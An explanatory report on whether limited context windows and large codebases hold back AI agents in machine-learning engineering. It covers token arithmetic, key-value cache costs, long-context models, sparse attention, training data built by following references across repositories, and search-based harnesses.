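# Context windows and codebase size as limits on AI help in machine-learning engineering

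## What a large machine-learning project asks a model to keep track of

Machine-learning (ML) engineers write the code that defines an AI model, choose its data and settings, train and test it on specialised hardware, and use the results to decide what to try next. They increasingly hand parts of this work to language models, which can read and edit a project's files and run commands. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the files and records of a large ML project often far exceed that limit. Whether better models and tools will remove this limit matters for any forecast of how much AI can speed up AI research, because engineering and debugging take up many of a researcher's hours.

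### Tokens, context windows and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each usually a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) put 100,000 tokens at about 75,000 English words for Claude, the company's language model. The ratio varies by model because developers choose how their models split text. The software vendor AI Toolbox, citing Anthropic's documentation, gives roughly 0.555 words per token for recent Claude models. If that figure is right, the same page of prose takes about 35% more tokens than it did in 2023.

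The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model learns from in training. Everything in a session counts toward this limit: the standing instructions, the user's messages, every file the model opens, the output of every command, the descriptions of its tools, and the model's own writing, including its reasoning before an answer. If the input alone exceeds the limit, the request fails.

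Context windows have grown quickly. Early models could process about 8,000 tokens, according to Google's *Long context*, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2. These are advertised windows, the lengths that developers state, and they can differ between products. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 1 million tokens through Anthropic's programming interface but 500,000 in its chat application. Usable context is the input length up to which a model stays above a stated accuracy on a given task. It varies by task and can be much shorter than the advertised window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as tokens accumulate.

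When a project does not fit in the context window, something has to select what goes in. Retrieval scores pieces of the collection for relevance and places the best-scoring ones in the window. In agentic search, the model selects material itself by running searches, opening files and following references over many steps. To do this it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. The model and harness together make an agent. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model as its source of reasoning and adds features such as working memory or tools. The agent in the code editor Cursor, for instance, can search and edit files, run commands and ask the user questions (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A long session fills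 the window with its own history. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the session with a short summary so that work can continue.

### Why one line can depend on many files

An ML project is built on framework code, general-purpose software such as PyTorch that handles the arithmetic and splits it across many processors. Model code uses the framework to define the particular network, its data loading and its training loop. Configuration files hold settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and launch scripts request the hardware and start the job. Every run produces experiment records, which consist of its configuration, its logs, metrics such as the error rate over time, and any notes the researchers kept.

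Even a one-person project ties these parts together closely. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter language model that Vergnes wrote in the evenings and trained on rented processors. One file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, specifies each run's model, dataset, optimizer, schedule and callbacks. Each piece of code is registered under a name, and the framework finds it by the name in the file. Changing one line is therefore enough to swap the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights based on its errors.

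Checking that line takes much more reading. The new name refers to code in another file, and the configuration may not give that file's location. The new optimizer has its own settings, and a learning rate that suited the old one may ruin training. The schedule changes the learning rate during training, so its code matters too. A callback (code that runs at set points during training) may save the optimizer's internal state, in which case a run saved with the old optimizer may fail to resume with the new one. Someone may also have tried the same swap six months ago and left a note that training diverged.

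Larger projects often layer their configuration, which makes settings harder to track. Suppose a base file sets the learning rate to 0.001, an experiment file overrides it with 0.0003, and the launch script passes 0.0006 on the command line. The run uses 0.0006. A model that has read one of the two files but not the launch script will use the wrong value, and nothing in that file will show that it was overridden.

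Training with a badly chosen setting usually runs to the end without crashing and produces a somewhat worse model. One researcher told Owen that bugs that produce wrong results without throwing an error are much harder to debug than explicit failures, and that help with them would be far more valuable.

A number in an experiment record also means little without the settings behind it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the contest's successive records and the change behind each. The 21st record was 176 seconds. A new timing method raised that entry's time to 179.8 seconds, and a newer version of PyTorch raised it to 180.8. The next improvement, a faster way of combining results across processors, brought the time down to 179.4 seconds. An agent comparing 179.4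 with the original 176 would conclude that the change slowed training, when it had saved 0.8%. Later in the list, a move to another build of PyTorch saved 4.2 seconds by itself, fourteen times as much as one redesign of the model's attention mechanism.

Vergnes's results table is similarly easy to misread. It lists two scores for the 3.8-billion-parameter model on a benchmark called CORE, 0.338 and 0.384. The higher-scoring version was trained on longer sequences (2,048 tokens instead of 1,024) and on more data (65.3 billion tokens instead of 57.3 billion), so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the longer sequences account for the gain.

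Some of the relevant facts are outside the repository. One of Owen's interviewees kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand and consulted the cluster's documentation to submit them. Another said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never mention.

### How much text this comes to

The conversions from tokens to lines of code are rough, and they come from companies that sell long context windows. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reports that the start-up Mirendil equates the 10-million-token window of its Fern model with 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines, enough for a codebase on the scale of Megatron-LM, a large framework for training language models. Google equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines, while Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) gives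 a figure of more than 75,000. The start-up Magic, in a 2024 announcement that Willison (2024) quoted, equated 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines.

| Source of the figure | Tokens per line | Lines in a 1-million-token window | Tokens for 1.1 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil, as 杨 reported | about 20 | 50,000 | 22 million |
| Google | 20 | 50,000 | 22 million |
| Anthropic | about 13 | 75,000 | 15 million |
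| Magic, as Willison quoted | about 10 | 100,000 | 11 million |

The agreement between Mirendil and Google is partly luck. Google assumes lines of 80 characters, which works out to about 4 characters per token, whereas Mirendil's numbers work out to lines of about 46 characters and 2.3 characters per token. The number of tokens per line depends on coding style and how the model splits text, and 10 to 20 is about as precise an estimate as these figures allow.

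A window of 1 million tokens therefore holds roughly 50,000 to 100,000 lines if it holds nothing else, but in practice it always holds other text too. Anthropic's current models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which would leave room for about 44,000 to 87,000 lines before counting any instructions or command output.

The last column of the table uses 1.1 million lines because that was the average size of the open-source repositories in Becker and colleagues' trial. A repository that large takes up 11 to 22 million tokens, so a 1-million-token window holds about 5% to 9% of it. The comparison overstates the difficulty of most tasks, since few changes depend on every line, but at this size a person or a program still has to choose what the model reads.

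Experiment records can take up more tokens than the code. A hypothetical but ordinary training run of 100,000 steps that logs a 50-token line of metrics every ten steps produces 500,000 tokens of log, and 200 such runs produce 100 million. Much of that is repetitive, and a short script can extract the final score of every run without a model reading the logs. The script is less useful for finding out why run 140 went wrong at step 62,000. Agents also add records of their work. Mirendil estimates that its 10-million-token window holds between a few dozen and about a hundred complete agent sessions, which implies 100,000 tokens or more for each. Mirendil (2026) describes the whole window as enough for days of an agent's work.

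### Telling a temporary obstacle from a lasting one

A contingent barrier is an obstacle that foreseeable improvements in models or tools would remove, while a durable barrier is one that would remain. An agent's failure on a large project is hard to classify this way because the failure alone doesn't show what caused it. If an agent leaves a training bug unfixed in a million-line repository, it may never have opened the right file, or it may have opened the file but misunderstood the mathematics, in which case a context window of any length would have made no difference.

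A test condition called oracle context helps to separate these cases. The experimenter gives the model exactly the material the task requires, then compares the result with an ordinary attempt that starts from the whole project. If the model succeeds with oracle context and fails without it, the obstacle is finding or holding information. If it fails both times, the obstacle is something else, such as reasoning or knowledge of the subject. If a model solves 80% of many tasks with oracle context and 50% without it, trouble finding or holding information accounts for 30 percentage points of its failures, and other obstacles account for the remaining 20.

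The method has weaknesses. Oracle context both supplies the right files and removes the wrong ones, so a gap between the two scores could come from poor search or from distraction by irrelevant text. A further condition, with the right files mixed in with many others, can separate these causes. Supplying the right files also gives away part of the answer, because locating a bug is often much of the work of fixing it. Finally, someone has to know in advance which material is relevant. This is easy for a bug with a known fix, but for an open research question, where the useful clue may be an odd curve in an old log, nobody may know until the work is finished.

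### What researchers have named as the obstacle

In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI published Owen's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about automating their own work. The interviewees named five obstacles. Four people raised reliability, and four raised open-ended planning, in which the agent must decide for itself what to try. Two raised deep reasoning, and two raised novelty. Three raised long-context reasoning, and one of them expected it to improve substantially within five years.

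The interviewee Owen quotes on this point was impatient with the marketing of windows of 3 million and 10 million tokens, and called the capacity to process a longer input “orthogonal to your ability to actually use that context”. Another interviewee, discussing GPT-4 and the design of GPU code, complained of both weak “context ingestion” and shallow reasoning. Owen remarked that deep reasoning and novelty also appear as bottlenecks in the general literature on automation, whereas using long context effectively is more specific to AI research and to agents built on language models.

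Owen (2024) interviewed only eight people for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Owen counted who brought a subject up in conversation, so the five who did not mention long context may well have agreed that it was a problem. The answers also reflect what the interviewees believed about the models of 2024. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage two sample engineering tasks: adding a sparser form of attention to an existing codebase and testing it, and tracing a timing bug in GPU code.

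A larger set of interviews followed a year later, when Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in 5, but context length does not appear among the constraints. Some participants described a threshold that models must cross before they can improve themselves, such as the ability to judge their own answers. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

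The limit may have gone unmentioned in Field and colleagues' interviews because it had begun to recede, but the two studies also asked different questions, which could explain the omission equally well. Owen asked researchers which features of their daily tasks would defeat an AI. Field and colleagues asked mainly about the course of automation, its risks and its governance, and a question about international red lines is unlikely to draw out a complaint about configuration files. Participants may also have raised the subject in other terms. In four interviews, they measured progress by the length of task an agent can finish, from one or two hours at the time to 40 hours or more in future, and an agent that works for 40 hours has to keep track of a great deal of text. One professor proposed as a milestone a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.

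People disagree about whether the barrier is temporary. Some developers expect windows to grow until a whole project fits. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, says applications can work with entire repositories “without lossy retrieval pipelines”. Others think search and notes will make such windows unnecessary. In early 2026, a Hacker News user called storystarling asked how an agent had coped with a 20,000-line project, and Willison replied that harnesses had become so good at searching for the code they need that windows of 200,000 and 400,000 tokens did not seem to limit work on much larger codebases. Sceptics expect some of the barrier to last, because a model can hold text without using it well and because engineers don't write down everything they know about a project.

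## The case that longer context windows will remove the barrier

People who expect longer windows to solve the problem point out that searches can miss relevant code. In the earlier example of layered configuration, the launch script overrode the learning rate set in both configuration files. An agent that searches the project for "learning_rate" finds those two files. If the launch script passes the value as "lr", the search misses it, and the agent can't tell from the results that a third value exists. A model with the whole repository in its window also has the launch script, whatever name the value has there.

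The argument also applies to experiment records. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who hands Mirendil's Fern model several days of logs from a failed run, along with the code and the results. The researcher doesn't have to guess which hour of the log matters.

Magic says in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) that a model can learn something either in training or from its context, and that a company's private code and documentation are not on the public internet for it to train on. According to 杨, Mirendil sees two ways to improve a model: adding parameters, which hold fixed knowledge, and lengthening the context, which lets the model read the task's own documents, code and history and rely less on outside search tools. Subquadratic objects to those tools because ranking, summarising or discarding text can lose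 information before anyone can tell whether the model will need it. The company concedes that having the model loop over the material in pieces often gives better answers, but says this is slow and expensive and can still miss something.

The case for longer windows assumes that a model can use what is in its window. Google advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini, and Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own eight-needle test at 512,000 to 1 million tokens. These scores only partly support the assumption, because finding planted facts is easier than following a setting through five files.

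### From 32,000 tokens to a million

The context window of OpenAI's GPT-4 reached about 32,000 tokens in 2023, according to AI Central's *The million token models*, and Anthropic expanded Claude's to 100,000 the same year. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a window of 128,000 tokens for general release, 1 million in a limited preview, and 10 million in research tests (Willison, 2024, *Our next-generation model*). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then offered 1 million and Meta's Llama 4 offered 10 million (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025, *Context Rot*). By early 2026 AI Central listed five models from five developers at 1 million and called window size a commodity.

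The figure has hardly changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000. AI Toolbox reports that Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, and that both companies' windows are about the same size as Claude Fable 5.2's.

Whether this plateau is temporary depends on which models one counts. Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) found in *OctoLong* that the windows of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have doubled every five months on average. At that rate, a window of 1 million tokens would take about 22 months to reach 22 million, the high estimate for an average repository in Becker and colleagues' trial. Google's windows have not kept that pace. Doubling every five months would have produced a window of about 97 million tokens in the 33 months between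 the Gemini 1.5 preview and the newest Gemini 4 model in November 2026. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) reports that Google first advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2 million tokens "coming soon" and then settled on 1 million.

### What each extra token costs

Most language models process text through a stack of layers, each of which uses a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. The thousandth token therefore requires a thousand comparisons. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 in total, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as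 many comparisons.

Keys and values don't change after the model has computed them, so software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context. Each layer runs several copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, side by side. The cache's size per token is 2 (one key and one value) × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads × the dimensions per head × the bytes per number.

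Magic calculated how much memory the context needs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 dimensions per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 megabytes, so a million tokens take about 516 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one user's million-token session would need seven of them, not counting the memory for the model's parameters.

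A similar formula from Magic estimates the attention computation for each generated token: layers × heads × dimensions per head × context length × 2. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 128 query heads, this gives about 4.1 trillion multiplications at a million tokens of context. The rest of the model needs about 405 billion, one for each parameter, regardless of context length. The processors also have to reread the whole cache from memory for each generated token.

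| Tokens in context | Key-value cache | H100s needed to hold the cache | Attention work in reading the input, relative to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52 GB | 1 | 0.5 times |
| 1 million | 516 GB | 7 | 5 times |
| 10 million | 5.2 TB | 65 | 51 times |
| 100 million | 52 TB | 646 | 510 times |

Llama 3.1's context window ends at 128,000 tokens, so the longer rows are calculated, and nobody runs the model at those lengths. They still show that attention is a minor part of the computation at 100,000 tokens and becomes the largest part somewhere between there and a million.

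### Why the largest developers stayed near a million

Google was testing context windows of 10 million tokens in early 2024, but almost three years later its products offer 1 million. The reason is more likely cost than a lack of technical ability. With ordinary attention, one user at a million tokens takes up as much cache memory as ten users at 100,000. Google limits the window by plan in its consumer app. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for people without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan, and 1 million only on the two plans above it.

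Users also have to wait for the model to process its entire input before it writes anything, a stage called prefill. Prefill takes more than two minutes for a full window on some models, according to AI Central. That delay is tolerable for a job that runs overnight, but not for an engineer waiting for a reply.

Providers differ on whether long inputs cost extra. OpenAI charged double for GPT-5.4 sessions that passed 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long inputs in March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $8 per million input tokens and a 98% discount for text the provider has already processed and kept in its cache. The discount matters a great deal for agents, which send the same long context again at every step. Input for an agent that takes 200 steps over a full million-token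 window would cost $1,600 without the discount and about $40 with it. With the discount, the same number of steps over a full 10-million-token window would cost about $400. A research lab might well pay that to diagnose a failed training run, but not to make a small edit such as renaming a variable.

Long windows also make training more expensive. nrehiew explains in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that a model that accepts a million tokens but was trained only on sequences of 4,000 is unlikely to be able to use its full window. Developers therefore have to train on long sequences, where attention takes the most computation, and find long texts whose distant parts are relevant to one another.

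Customers may also not want longer windows. According to Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026), Nvidia researchers argue that models rarely need their whole window, and that regular summaries and keyword searches usually work as well as reading everything, at a fraction of the cost. Cheaper attention should restart the growth in window size if cost held the leading developers back, but it may not if the reason is weak demand.

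### Making long windows cheaper

Engineers have several ways to cut these costs, and they can combine them.

Cache compression is the most direct method. Llama 3.1 405B already uses a form of it in which 128 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With a separate set for every head, the cache would be sixteen times as large, or about 8.3 terabytes for a million tokens. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the cache, at some loss of precision. A system can also merge or discard the entries that seem least useful, but it risks losing a line that the model needs.

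Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding tokens and updates it with each new one, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the context. If a version of Llama 3.1 405B kept attention in only 12 of its 126 layers and stored its cache at one byte per number, the cache for 10 million tokens would take about 246 gigabytes, less than half of what the original design needs for 1 million.

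But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything. Magic makes this criticism of purely recurrent models and adds that popular tests hide the weakness. In a common test, the model has to retrieve an odd sentence inserted into a long novel, and it can pass by learning to keep whatever looks out of place. Much of an experiment record consists of run identifiers, random seeds and loss values, which are nearly impossible to compress and don't stand out until somebody asks about them. Hybrid models include a few attention layers so that they can still retrieve such details.

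Sparse attention keeps the cache but compares each token with only a chosen subset of earlier positions. Most of the design problem is choosing that subset. If the system has to score every earlier position to do so, the computation for scoring grows with the square of the context length. Subquadratic says its method chooses positions based on the text's content, and that the computation for both choosing and attending grows linearly. By its figures, each attention layer needs 23 times less computation than ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at 4 million. The saving grows roughly in proportion to length, as expected when linear growth replaces quadratic growth. The cache still needs memory for the whole context, because every key and value has to stay available in case a later token selects it.

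Sparse attention also weakens the original argument for long windows, which was that the model cannot miss a file. A model that attends to only a selection of its context is running a search, and that search can fail. It is less likely to miss a file than an agent's keyword search, because it runs again for every token, it works on the model's internal representations rather than on exact words, and training can improve it. In the learning-rate example, it would have a fair chance of connecting "lr" with "learning_rate".

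*UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) offers some evidence that selecting passages inside a model can work better than having it read everything. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds fewer than 500,000 trainable parameters, which use the model's internal representations to score chunks of text and pass on the best ones. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares few words with the passage that answers it, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 1.0% with the full text to 24.8% with selection. On LV-Eval, the score at 256,000 tokens rose from about 50 to 54.7. Selection also took less computation than full reading at about 32,000 tokens and above. Accuracy of 24.8% is still poor, and the large gain on NoLiMa reflects the model's weakness with the full text as much as the method's strength. Still, the results suggest that for some questions, including the rest of the text lowers accuracy.

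Position encodings can limit how long a text a model can interpret, which is a separate problem from the compute needed to run it. Attention alone ignores word order, so models add a signal for position. The most common scheme, RoPE, groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. For pair number i out of d/2, the angle per token is b^(−2i/d), where d is the number of dimensions and b is a constant called the base. The early pairs complete many rotations even in a short text, but the late pairs rotate so slowly that a text longer than any in training produces angles that did not occur in training.

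Raising the base slows the rotation. Paul and colleagues raised it from 1 million to 10 million when they extended Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With 128 dimensions per head, the slowest pair of dimensions turned about 0.04 radians over 32,000 tokens under the old base. Under the new base, it turns about 0.017 radians over 128,000 tokens, which is inside the range covered in the model's earlier training. The change takes one line of configuration, but the model needs further training to adapt to it.

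### Training a model to follow code across repositories

That further training needs suitable text, and ordinary code is a poor source. In Paul and colleagues' sample, half of the documents made from single repositories were shorter than about 4,900 tokens. Single repositories also leave out much of the code they depend on. A training script, for example, calls functions from PyTorch and a dozen other libraries that are defined in other repositories. Books are longer, but a model can predict most of a page from the few pages before it, so it learns little about using distant text.

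The OctoLong pipeline follows these references. Paul and colleagues began with 12,000 actively maintained Python repositories and kept 92,000 good-quality files as starting points. For each file, the pipeline installs the project with all its libraries and finds every call to a function or class. It uses a language server, the tool that lets a code editor jump to a definition, to locate the code behind each call, and places that code in front of the file. The pipeline repeats the process on the code it has just added, up to ten steps deep or until the document reaches 128,000 tokens. In the finished document, the deepest dependencies come first and the starting file comes last.

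To check that these documents tie distant text together, Paul and colleagues measured how often a model predicts a token much better with the full text than with only the preceding 2,000 or so tokens. This was true of 0.87% of tokens in books, 1.82% in single repositories and about 7% in the cross-repository documents. There is also no shortage of long documents, since with a limit of fifteen steps, the longest 1% ran to nearly 10 million tokens or more.

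The researchers then trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on about 50 billion tokens, 12% of them from the new documents. For comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of the same size that followed an earlier recipe and had no cross-repository code.

| Test | What it measures | 8B model with OctoLong data | 8B model with the earlier mixture |
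|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE V2, code tasks | Tracing calls through a repository and comparing two versions of it | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| LongCodeQA | Answering questions about a repository | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| RepoQA | Finding a function from a description | 64.8 | 61.6 |
| BFCL V3 | Calling tools correctly | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| τ²-Bench | Completing tasks with tools and a simulated user | 27.4 | 22.4 |

The gains of three to five points are consistent, and they extend to agent tasks that involve no repository. Larger models did better, with scores on τ²-Bench rising from 15.9 for the smallest to 34.7 for the largest. Scores barely fell when inputs grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is unusual so close to the limit of a model's window.

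However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cross-repository code, because the two mixtures also differ in other ways. Books fell from 30% of the earlier recipe to under 10% of the new one, while academic papers rose from 4% to almost 19%. Some of the gain may come from those changes. The score of 29.9 on tracing calls and comparing versions is also low, and those are the tasks closest to what an engineer does before changing a line in a large project.

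OctoLong has two further limits that matter for ML work. Its models are limited to 128,000 tokens of context and 14 billion parameters, both far below the leading models. Its pipeline also can't follow a call from one programming language into another. ML frameworks make such calls constantly, because their Python functions pass the heavy arithmetic to compiled code written in C++ or GPU languages. Bugs in how these two layers fit together are among the hardest to find, and this kind of training data contains few examples of calls between them.

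### Windows of 4, 10 and 100 million tokens

Magic went furthest and earliest, announcing LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens, in August 2024. The company said that with the window full, its replacement for attention needed about 1,000 times less compute per generated token than the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, and that one user's context took up a small fraction of a single H100's memory.

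Magic tested LTM-2-mini with HashHop, a benchmark it devised that fills the window with shuffled pairs of random strings. One pair links string A to B, another links B to C, and the model has to follow the chain. Because the strings are random, the model can't compress them or guess which ones matter. The chains resemble code in which a variable takes its value from a variable in another file. When LTM-2-mini wrote out every link, its recall was 100% up to 32 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. When it had to go from A to C without writing down B, recall at 100 million tokens was 80%, and it got worse when the model had to jump three or more links.

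These are Magic's own results, from a model it had trained on such strings. For real code, Magic trained a separate prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. The prototype built a calculator with an unfamiliar interface library and added a password-strength meter to an open-source project. Magic said the prototype did not yet write code well enough and that the company was training a large version of LTM-2.

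No such model has reached the public. According to LLM Reference, LTM-2-mini never became available either. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explains part of what happened. In late 2024 the company trained a small model designed for very long windows, but its attempts to scale up "kept blowing up". It went back to the basics of stable training and spent much of the next two years making that training more efficient. Magic now describes its long-context work as quite mature, still counts long context among the three ingredients it considers sufficient for automating AI research, and says it looks forward to a release. The problem it describes arose in scaling up training, which the arithmetic of attention and caches doesn't cover.

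Several companies announced long windows in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) covered the July launch of Protea, which the start-up Refiant offers for reading an entire company codebase at once. Mirendil followed in October with Fern 0.1, which also has a 10-million-token window. Fern has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, and Mirendil presents it as an efficient model for large volumes of agent work rather than as a rival to the most capable systems. Small companies lead on length, perhaps partly because they can design a model around long context from the start and because a long window gives customers a reason to choose a model that is weaker in other ways.

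Fern's intended uses closely match the needs of ML engineers. Besides work on large repositories, 杨 lists debugging from logs, reviewing complete records of what an agent did, and auditing training data for duplicates, worthless text and contamination (test questions that have ended up in the training set). Auditing suits a long window particularly well because two near-identical documents can be millions of tokens apart, and an auditor may not know in advance what to search for.

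There is little evidence so far that Fern can do these things. Mirendil says it confirmed that the long window basically works on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracing tasks, and has promised full results later. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that in mid-November the company still listed access as coming soon, with no release date. Mirendil is also training two larger base models.

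Subquadratic's Savant model, released on December 2, 2026, has a window of 4 million tokens and was trained directly on sequences of several million. The company measured a median wait of about 10 seconds before the first token of an answer at 1 million tokens of input, and 45 seconds at 4 million. Four times the text took 4.4 times as long, so the wait also shows the near-linear growth that Subquadratic claims for its attention method. If those times hold in ordinary use, they largely remove the delay that makes full windows impractical for interactive work.

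Savant's 4-million-token window is smaller than Subquadratic had led people to expect. Earlier in 2026, the developer news site daily.dev reported that the company's first model had a 12-million-token window and that the company was aiming for 50 million by the last quarter of the year. Savant could hold roughly a fifth to a third of an average repository from Becker and colleagues' trial.

Subquadratic reported Savant's scores, just as Mirendil reported Fern's RULER check. At the full 4 million tokens, Savant averaged 92.6% over RULER's 13 tasks. That average is high, but it could hide a serious weakness, since twelve perfect scores and one of about 4% would give the same figure. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering by agents, Savant scored 66.4%, against 71.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 66.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 59.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Savant's window has not put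 it ahead on coding, but DeepSWE's tasks may not need 4 million tokens. A fairer test would use projects too large to fit in the other models' context windows.

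## The case that search, notes and summaries will remove it instead

No engineer holds a million lines of code in mind. Someone who joins a team that maintains a large training framework reads a small part of it, learns roughly where things are, and looks up the rest when a task requires it. They search for a name, open the file, follow the call, run the program to see what it does, and write down what they will need later. A model that can search, run code and keep notes can work the same way, and it reads far faster. On this view, a window that holds the whole repository would be convenient but not necessary, and the limit will disappear as harnesses improve.

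*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It distinguishes the length of a task, measured in steps, from the length of a model's context, because people often confuse the two. A harness can complete a task of many steps with a short context by summarising or discarding old material, though the survey adds that this poses some risk to correctness. It also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so better harnesses could remove part of the barrier without any change to the model.

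The comparison with people is weak in one respect. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *AOCI* that developers rely on mental models built up over months, whereas a language model starts each session with none. Search, notes and summaries have to make up for that lack.

To compare the methods, suppose an engineer asks for every place in a project that sets the learning-rate schedule, and there are five. The base configuration file specifies a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. An experiment file lengthens the warm-up, the early period in which the rate rises. A Python function called `build_scheduler` builds the schedule from these settings. A launch script passes `--decay linear`, which replaces the cosine curve with a straight line. Finally, a callback halves the learning rate whenever the loss stops falling. It writes to the optimizer directly, in a line that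 contains `lr` but not "schedule".

### Looking code up in an index

Most of the computation in embedding-based retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits every file into chunks of perhaps 50 lines, and an encoder model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When someone asks a question, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the software ranks the chunks by how closely their embeddings match it, usually using cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a chunk embedding c, this equals q·c / (|q||c|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software then puts the ten or twenty best matches into the language model's context window.

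For the learning-rate request, this method would almost certainly return `build_scheduler` and probably the base configuration file. It would also return tests and documentation that discuss schedules without setting one. The callback's text is mostly about stalled losses, so it might rank fortieth and never reach the model. Splitting can also separate the line that names the cosine schedule from the warm-up setting below it, so the second chunk no longer shows which schedule the setting belongs to. The request was also for every place, and a ranking doesn't show when the list is complete.

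A structural index records connections between parts of the code instead of similarities. A program parses the source code, lists every function, class and file, and stores a link wherever one calls or imports another. The model can then start at `build_scheduler` and follow the links to every caller without guessing. The OctoLong pipeline used the same kind of lookup to assemble its training documents.

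The typical failure is a missed connection that exists only when the program runs. In a project like Vergnes's, the framework finds code by a name in a YAML file, so no import links the file to the function. The launch script's `--decay linear` is plain text to a Python parser, and the callback never calls `build_scheduler`. A search of the graph from `build_scheduler` would miss the other four places unless someone had written extra rules for configuration files and scripts.

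### Searching step by step

In agentic search, the model works without an index. It might first search the text for "schedule", which finds the base configuration file and `build_scheduler`. It opens that function, finds an argument called `decay`, and searches for that word, which leads to the launch script. It also finds that the schedule works by writing to the optimizer's `lr` field, so it searches for other code that writes to that field and finds the callback. Each result suggests the next query, so the model can reach code whose name it could not have predicted at the start.

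The agent can also run a short test, log the learning rate and compare it with a cosine curve. A mismatch shows that something else is changing the rate. But the test can miss the callback, which acts only when the loss stalls, because a hundred steps may end before that happens.

Agentic search tends to fail by stopping too early or reading too much. A search for "lr" in a million lines of code can return thousands of matches. All of that output stays in the context window, and the model becomes less accurate as irrelevant text accumulates. Many harnesses therefore have the main agent send a short brief to a sub-agent with its own context window. The sub-agent might read 60 files and return five lines, so the main agent's context grows by a few hundred tokens instead of 200,000.

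The weak point is the hand-off between the main agent and the sub-agent. Suppose the main agent asks where the project defines its schedule. The sub-agent correctly answers `build_scheduler`, but the user's question was broader. The main agent has seen none of the files, so it has little reason to doubt the reply.

### An index against a sub-agent

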